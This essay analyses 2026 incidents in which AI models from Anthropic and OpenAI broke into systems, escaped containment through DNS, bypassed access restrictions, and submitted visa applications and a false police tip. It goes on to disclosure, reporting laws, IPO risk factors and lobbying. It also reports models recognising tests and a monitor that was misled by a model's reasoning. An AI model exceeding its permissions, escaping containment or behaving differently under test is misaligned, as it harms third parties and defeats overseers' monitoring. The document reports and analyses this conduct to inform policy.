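Anthropic's next report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), came out on 9 October and covered less serious behaviour in ordinary tests and internal use. It describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or payment, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites, including federal, state and local government sites.

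A State Department official gave details that Anthropic had left out, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). An Anthropic model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the department's public website. The department had not processed any of them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had also sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. It was supposed to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of those pages had a tip form. Anthropic had prohibited it from logging in, making purchases or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms in general. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police said that the tip was dated 18 July and that their system had marked it as spam. They called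 the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems a fair description of the damage, but a false murder tip could have wasted detectives' time or put suspicion on an innocent person if the spam filter had missed it. Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked reliably.

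### Did one disclosure lead to another?

| Event | Found | Disclosed | Who disclosed first | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI admits its role on 21 July | Hugging Face | The victim detected the attack |
| Three break-ins by Claude models, the earliest in April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Internal review after OpenAI's disclosure |
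| Mythos 5 exceeds the limits of a British government test | By 4 August | 4 August | AI Security Institute | The tester's own findings |
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 in January | August | 9 September | Anthropic | Collecting transcripts for METR |
| OpenAI agent escapes through DNS | 20 September | 25 September | OpenAI | Automatic monitoring |
| OpenAI agents misuse government websites | By 25 September | 25 September | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's review and Transluce's investigation |
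| Claude submits visa applications and a police tip, May to August | Late September | 9 October | Anthropic | Internal review |

The link between OpenAI's July statement and Anthropic's search is unusually well documented. Anthropic said it searched because of the statement, and it began two days later and looked for the same kind of failure. It had kept the transcripts for months, so it could have looked earlier.

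The later disclosures are less clearly linked to one another. Anthropic found its models' use of government websites in late September, around the time that OpenAI disclosed similar behaviour, but Anthropic had already promised on 9 September to report more often on its models' conduct. OpenAI's September disclosure came from a review that began with its own Hugging Face incident, with help from Transluce. Neither company appears to have cited a legal duty as its reason for publishing, and journalists were not the first to reveal any of the incidents in the table.

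Anthropic had urged other laboratories to search their records too, but Google and xAI do not appear to have reported any comparable incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions in passing that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, but Meta does not seem to have published a detailed report like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. These companies may have searched and found nothing, contained their tests better, not searched at all, or told only the government. As with tests missing from a system card, the lack of a public report does not indicate which explanation is correct.

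### More reports or worse models?

Suppose a company notices 10% of the 50 incidents its models cause in one quarter and 60% of the 30 they cause in the next. It would report 5 incidents and then 18, even though its models had become safer. The number of reports reliably tracks the number of incidents only if the company notices the same share of them each quarter.

Anthropic's second search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as its first. The incidents it disclosed in July and September had happened as early as January and April, so the cluster of reports that summer partly reflects when Anthropic searched. The incidents were also rare. Those disclosed in July involved 6 of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.

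Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's newer models behave better. In a simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about this result because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

However, better detection does not explain everything. Hugging Face itself noticed the July attack, so its discovery did not depend on a developer searching old records. OpenAI's models had to find and exploit an unknown flaw to get out, which less capable models might not have managed. More capable models can cause more serious incidents even if they misbehave less often.

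Detection is also incomplete. One of the new monitors Anthropic tested would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. Anthropic later cited the incidents when it raised its published rating of the risk from misaligned models, but said its arguments probably still supported the old rating of "very low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the change reflected uncertainty rather than new evidence.

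### From a private framework to a public demand

The executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary system for testing powerful models before release. The White House presented the finished framework to companies at a meeting in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so companies had to work partly from memory. The framework's definition of a frontier model was also vague, and one source summarised the government's approach as "you know what I mean".

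The framework had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, even though the attack on Hugging Face had just shown that a model can do damage before release. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that former officials warned in August that autonomous agents could also get into government systems by accident.

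The administration changed its position on 9 October, after Anthropic told it about the visa applications and other cases. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. They said reporting was "not optional" and that the government would not tolerate delay.

As Curi and colleagues pointed out, officials did not explain how they would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. They also did not define an incident or specify a number of days instead of "immediately". The task force referred to a memorandum of understanding with the companies, but the accord the companies signed at the White House in September was voluntary. The demand therefore looks legally weak, though companies may obey it anyway because they want government contracts and remember the June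 export order.

The European Union has clearer powers. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

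The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The argument is stronger for OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never meant to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product that took part in the same attack. If the Commission decides that the exemption covers these incidents, the Act would not apply to the stage at which developers most often run models without their usual safeguards.

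### How the legal deadlines would apply

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies can comply with the European Act by following a code of practice, which sets its own deadlines. The last column applies each deadline to the three break-ins that Anthropic had identified by 24 July, as if all these rules had been in force and covered them.

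| Rules | Main threshold | Time to report | Maximum fine | Anthropic's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 27 July |
| EU code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models that sign it | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | 29 July |
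| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; fines apply above $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | 8 August |

Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. That timing would have met California's deadline. To meet the other two deadlines, the company would have had to report to the authorities before it published. These laws require a report to a regulator, so telling the affected organisations would not have been enough.

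A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors could find incidents that a company has overlooked or decided not to report.

California's law probably did not cover the break-ins. It defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face or in Anthropic's incidents. Axios also reported that state laws did not cover what had happened at Hugging Face.

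The deadlines also begin only when a company discovers an incident, so they never begin for a company that never checks its transcripts. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, and none of these deadlines would have revealed it sooner. Requiring companies to keep transcripts and search them regularly would do more to expose such incidents than shortening the deadlines. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and far less for the leading developers.

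### Did the companies pay for their candour?

OpenAI and Anthropic received criticism and scrutiny that their quieter competitors avoided. After Anthropic's July report, Representative Lori Trahan called for congressional hearings and said, "We can’t run AI safety on the honor system", according to CFO Dive. The White House task force said it expected Anthropic to provide "remediation services" to the affected organisations and any Americans harmed. Emil Michael, one of the task force's co-chairs, had opposed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The European investigations would also concern only the two companies that had disclosed the most.

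This is weak evidence that governments punish candour itself. OpenAI and Anthropic had also caused the damage they reported, so officials would have had reason to investigate however they had learned of it. Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic had been too slow to tell them. The American government had restricted Anthropic's models in June, but it does not appear to have fined either company or restricted its models over these incidents. It also extended its reporting demand to every AI company.

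Anthropic's July report is the best test of voluntary disclosure, because two of the three organisations had not noticed the incidents and might never have. Anthropic could probably have kept those incidents quiet. Publishing them earned it some credit for honesty, but also invited questions it would have avoided by not reporting them. OpenAI had less choice about disclosing the Hugging Face incident, because Hugging Face was already investigating.

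Other fields protect people who report mistakes. American pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA, unless the case involves an accident or a crime. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks prevents people from suing a company solely because it submitted a required report. California exempts AI incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymous summaries, so competitors can learn less from them.

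An AI law could similarly promise lower fines to a company that finds an incident through its own search and reports it on time. Victims should still be able to claim compensation for the harm, or the law would protect carelessness as well as reward honesty. The law would also need a much heavier penalty for concealment, because otherwise a company that expects nobody else to find an incident would still do better by staying silent. Outside investigators such as Transluce make staying silent riskier, but they found OpenAI's agents because the agents had left traces on the open web, and most transcripts stay inside the company.

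## Share sales, lobbying and the motives behind risk warnings

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic issued some of their most serious warnings about AI while they were preparing to sell shares and asking Congress for new rules. Many critics concluded that the warnings were good for business, but they disagree about how the companies profit from them.

### How a warning could pay

A warning about a model's dangers can also advertise it, because customers may infer that a model powerful enough to threaten humanity can handle ordinary work such as accounting. Altman called Anthropic's caution over Mythos "fear-based marketing". The State of AI, a news site, argues that talk of existential risk has cheaply set Anthropic apart from its competitors for five years.

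In the Associated Press report *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, September 2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracts people from dangers that exist today, and pointed out that military AI systems already help to kill people. Butterick, a lawyer for plaintiffs in several copyright cases against AI companies, complains in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that science-fiction scenarios express fear without leading to realistic changes in policy.

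The most common accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them and use those rules against smaller rivals. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Sacks had an interest too, as a venture capitalist who invests in start-ups. Anthropic replied that start-ups were among its most important customers and that it had supported exempting small companies from California's law.

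People on both the right and the left worry about regulatory capture. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson, in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), recalls that the American airline regulator approved no new major carriers in 40 years. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more concentrated. That could be true even if all the warnings are sincere.

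### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called all three accusations "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

Alexander's first reason is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on deep learning, both campaign about the danger. The third winner, Yann LeCun, is not worried and runs an AI company. Other people risked losing money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

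This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but weaker evidence about why a company voices it at a particular moment or links it to a particular bill. Surveys can also attract people who already care about the subject, and the extinction question did not cover Amodei's September warning that a takeover of the internet was possible within a year.

Alexander also points out that the companies' leaders worried about AI risk before they founded them. Amodei took part in a long discussion about the risk of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, while an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing organisations would cooperate on safety. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

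These statements are hard to explain as a plan to raise the price of shares that did not yet exist. But a belief that predates a company can still serve its commercial interests. Anyone who thinks AI will become powerful enough to be dangerous also has a reason to think it will be very profitable, so the same belief can lead to both fear and commercial ambition. Alexander's own history of OpenAI includes people with different priorities. When an adviser hired by Amodei proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race, Greg Brockman reportedly kept asking how OpenAI would raise money and win.

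Finally, Alexander argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". The warnings have hurt the companies. Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX", officials rejected the companies' request for antitrust relief, and consumers sued them over their talk of slowing down. But companies sometimes adopt foolish plans, and this one makes some sense for Anthropic, which courts business customers partly by emphasising safety.

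A separate problem with the distraction theory is that the companies were drawing attention to present harms. Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two main reasons for slowing down, and both companies published reports that summer on break-ins by their own models. They said much less about military uses, so Shoker's objection is stronger on that subject.

Alexander's evidence therefore refutes the claim that executives made up the danger to sell products, but people who sincerely fear AI may still tend to favour the warnings and remedies that suit their companies.

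### The race to list

No company had gone public on an American exchange at a value above $1 trillion, and Axios counted three that might do so in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each wanted to list before the other. Reuters reported that each saw an early listing as a way to influence how investors would value it and to establish its chief executive as the leading voice of AI. Executives at both companies pressed their bankers for news of the other's plans, and some banks set up internal barriers to prevent leaks. Analysts cited in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* thought there might not be enough investor demand for two such offerings at once.

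Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its IPO filing on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies also published warnings about the pace of AI and released their most powerful models yet in the same two weeks.

| 2026 | Warnings | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself*; OpenAI also warns that AI is outpacing regulation | Both file confidentially to list and launch new models |
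| Mid-September | Amodei calls for a slower pace; Altman agrees | Altman says OpenAI will not list until 2027 |
| Late September | Altman takes part in a UN Security Council meeting on AI | OpenAI is seeking $30 billion from private investors |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Anthropic files publicly to list |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research | The same announcement is part of its revised filing |
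| 19 November | | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

These companies were nearly always launching a product or raising money in 2026, so almost any warning would have come close to one or the other, however suspicious the timing looks. The September warnings also had other obvious triggers, including the summer's break-ins and a public revolt by Anthropic's own researchers.

OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fit well with the theory that AI developers warn about risks to boost their stock. According to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Altman joined the warnings while postponing the share sale they were supposed to help, and called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, reported the delay alongside the growing alarm about safety.

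But OpenAI had been considering delaying its IPO since June for financial reasons. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report about unstable technology shares. Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. The decision is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of money.

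The warnings also did not obviously help OpenAI raise money privately. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Growing competition or the fall in technology shares could explain the shortfall just as well as fear of AI.

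### Warnings from employees

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, resigned publicly in early September. Coxon said frontier laboratories were "gambling with our lives" and called for a pause. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic as head of alignment science, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei's essay appeared a few days later.

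The State of AI reports that Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. This is a former insider's direct statement that rivalry weakens safety, but it is a general judgement from someone who had worked there for less than a year. Alexander thinks the resignation probably cost Coxon millions of dollars in shares. Giving up that much money would make the concern more credible, though Coxon could still be mistaken.

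The resignation also suggests a motive that the three accusations leave out, which is retaining staff. Anthropic depends on researchers who could easily work elsewhere, many of whom care about safety, and Amodei's call for a slower pace may have helped to keep them. AP's sources thought the companies had treated Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders of the industry, but an executive who wants to reassure worried staff can also agree with them.

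On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's listing, Axios published an article based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarises the article. Staff feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and accused managers of putting competition ahead of safety. One of their main worries was that models can now recognise a test and behave better during it. Others inside the companies were confident that humans could stay in control.

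The interviews are among the best evidence that competition affects safety decisions, because they come from people close to those decisions at two rival companies. But worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the interviews do not show how common the fear is. The summary also does not identify any specific test or safeguard that managers cut to beat a competitor.

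Amodei said after the listing that safety and rapid development did not necessarily conflict. He promised that Anthropic would not speed up training and deployment until it was confident of keeping control, despite any commercial or political pressure. Anthropic's later delay of its main training run fits that promise.

### A securities filing and a system card

Anthropic (2026) filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October. Six weeks earlier, Semafor had asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the company's lawyers would turn Coxon's warning into a risk factor, a danger that a company must describe to investors. The rules for an S-1 differ greatly from those for a system card.

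| | S-1 | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Investors | Customers, researchers and the public |
| Who may be liable | The company, its directors, the executives who sign it and the banks that sell the shares | Mainly the company, under consumer-protection and AI laws |
| Required content | All material risks to the investment, along with finances and governance | Some safety information under state law; the company chooses most of the tests |
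| Usual wording | Events that "could adversely affect our business" | Test results and the company's interpretation of them |

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the filing contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot.

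The Securities and Exchange Commission does not check that the contents of a prospectus are true. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its S-1, as every company does, that the Commission had not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

Anthropic's IPO filing discussed risk at length. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta when it listed. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages on risk out of 335. xAI's owner, SpaceX, devoted 38 pages out of more than 250 to risk.

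Several of Anthropic's warnings concern its internal use of AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that misaligned models could undermine its safety research or introduce weaknesses into future models. Anthropic added that it might become less able to measure alignment because models were getting better at hiding their goals. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

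Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that capabilities might advance faster than it could develop safeguards. It also told investors that an accident at any frontier developer could cause a backlash against all of them, which gives it a financial interest in its rivals' safety.

The State of AI is only partly right that the threat of lawsuits makes such warnings from Anthropic more serious than public essays. The law punishes falsehoods and omissions but seldom punishes a company for describing too many dangers. Adding a paragraph takes almost no effort and might defeat a lawsuit, so lawyers include remote risks along with likely ones. Mowshowitz found much of the filing to be repetitive standard text.

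A risk factor also doesn't have to state a probability. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, but a lawyer could use the same conditional sentence whether the chance was 25% or one in a million. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) accordingly describes how hard it is for investors to weigh the technology's promise against its dangers.

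Anthropic's statements about past events are more informative. It told investors that four of its models had got into other organisations' systems during tests, and that in one case a model had changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Courts can hold companies liable for describing such events as mere possibilities. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company because it had allegedly warned of possible security problems while concealing one it had already found. This liability may help explain why Anthropic, over two weeks of revisions, changed a warning about accelerating research into a statement that it had met its threshold.

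OpenAI's draft was still confidential in early December, so investors cannot yet compare how it and Anthropic describe the same dangers under the same rules. Once a company has listed, shareholders can also sue over a misleading system card if it affects the share price. That could make Anthropic's cards more accurate, or just longer and more guarded.

### What the share price can show

Anthropic's offering comprised 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion in total. *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (Katz, 2026) reported that the price was above the expected range. The first-day figures below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), and the later ones from BriefTea's *Anthropic Shares Jump 11% Back Above $83 IPO Price* and AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45,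 its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

| Date | Anthropic's share price | The wider market |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 (offer price) | Fears of an AI bubble |
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 | Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% |
| Following week | Low of $73.85 | Technology shares had been falling for weeks |
| 27 November | About $92, up 11% on the day | S&P 500 heading for its best week in three years |
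| 30 November | Closed at $106.45, up about 16% on the day | |

By 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offer price, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

Investors evidently bought the shares despite the warnings, but the prices do not show whether the warnings raised or lowered Anthropic's value. Anthropic published its risk factors more than three weeks before trading began, so there is no market price from before the warnings for comparison. It published its finances and voting structure in the same document, and these could also have affected the price. Much of the information was not new, because Anthropic had been talking about catastrophic risk for years.

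The first-day rise of 17% proves little either. Banks usually set the offer price low enough to attract buyers, and the economist Jay Ritter puts the average first-day gain for American listings since 1980 at about 19%. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that American share indexes hit seven-month lows that day. Anthropic's shares then rose 44% from their low to the close on 30 November, although the risk factors in the prospectus had not changed.

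A better test would take a single piece of risk news that reached investors while the shares were trading, and subtract the movement of similar companies' shares from the price change that followed. The price rise after Anthropic delayed its training run is a starting point, but with one company and a few weeks of volatile trading, an ordinary daily movement can easily hide the effect of a disclosure.

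### The bill Anthropic circulated

Lobbying shows more directly what a company wants. On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators who tested models would not need a licence, and the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk in order to block it. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

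The terms do not look much like the capture that Sacks described. Cheap, unlicensed evaluation would not keep a start-up out of the market. The bill would mainly have reduced the burden on large developers and done little for small companies, because it would have overridden California's and New York's laws, which already reserve their strictest duties for large developers. The court requirement would help whichever developer had the most capable model, because officials are most likely to want to block that model.

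After the June export order, Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to want judges involved. But a government that must prove a catastrophe is imminent may act too late, especially when the developer holds most of the evidence. The draft therefore fits poorly with Amodei's warnings. He has since called for a much stricter law, with speed limits and embedded evaluators.

OpenAI has changed its position on regulation more than once. In 2023 Altman proposed to the Senate that powerful models require licences. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train, while Anthropic said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". AP reported that by September 2026 the heads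 of OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted regulation and independent testing before release, and that OpenAI wanted independent auditors if the government would not regulate.

OpenAI fought SB 1047, which it probably would not have done if it had planned all along to shut out rivals through regulation. Its changes in position could reflect the growing abilities of its models or changes in what was politically popular. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that has fought state AI laws. On the opposing side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

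### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike Anthropic's draft, none would override stronger state laws. Their terms suggest that the proposals differ in which companies they would burden.

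| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Who would probably bear the heaviest burden |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Smaller frontier developers, relative to their revenue |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model's release | Companies that release often, and those that publish model weights |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | The leading developers, and any company too poor to pay for a serious accident |

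Fixed costs are the simplest way for regulation to favour large companies. Suppose that complying with a law costs every frontier developer $20 million a year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the cost would be about 0.03% of its annual revenue, compared with 4% for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million. Exempting small companies solves much of this problem, but a well-funded newcomer with little revenue and a very capable model could be as dangerous as an established company.

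Schiff's proposal comes closest to Erickson's airline regulator, because a company would need permission to release an advanced model. Publishers of model weights would probably face the strictest review, since nobody can recall weights after others copy them. A slow regulator would also hurt the leading companies, which earn the most from being first to sell a new model.

The SAFE AI Act would be an odd choice for a leader trying to protect its position. Limits on how fast capabilities grow would hold back the leading company while others caught up, unless the limits also slowed those others. Liability would cover incidents like the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic reported. It could still favour rich companies, because insurers may not cover the largest accidents and Anthropic has far more cash than a start-up to pay for one. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18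 months, and developers could release several new models in that time.

### Telling concern from self-interest

One would expect both a frightened company and a calculating one to issue public warnings, request regulation, publish long lists of risk factors and refuse to slow down alone. Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company would accept embedded evaluators by itself but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A selfish company would set that condition to protect its sales, while a sincere one might set it because it believed that a careless rival would otherwise take the lead.

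The two motives lead to different behaviour when safety measures burden a company more than its competitors. A sincerely worried company should accept a limit that falls mainly on itself, publish bad news that nobody else would have found, and say the same things in private as in public. A selfish one should prefer rules that burden it little and disclose only what the law requires.

Anthropic's record includes both kinds of behaviour. It publicly disclosed break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed, and its chief executive supports speed limits that would restrict a leading developer. It also circulated a bill that would have made its own models hard to block. OpenAI paused training, but it has supported approval before release in some years and opposed it in others. Internal messages about why the companies chose these positions would be better evidence than their public statements,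 and lawsuits may eventually make some public.

Even proof that a company issued a warning out of self-interest would not make the warning false. If other evidence suggests a 20% chance that a danger is real, and the company would issue the same warning either way, the warning carries no information and the chance remains 20%, even if the company hoped to profit. If the company would instead warn 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it is not, its warning should raise the estimate to about 43%.

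A sincere warning can still be wrong. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) accepts that AI leaders may be well-intentioned but thinks they live in an echo chamber and are often wrong, citing the alarm over GPT-2 among other examples. If experts inside and outside the companies learned their fears from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts.

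A speaker's motives matter less when other people can check the claim. Britain's AI Security Institute could test whether Mythos was able to attack a network, and Hugging Face had records of the break-in, so nobody had to trust Amodei or Altman about either. Nobody can run a similar test of whether AI will cause human extinction within a decade, so people have to rely more on the judgement of experts, many of whom work for the companies or hold their shares.
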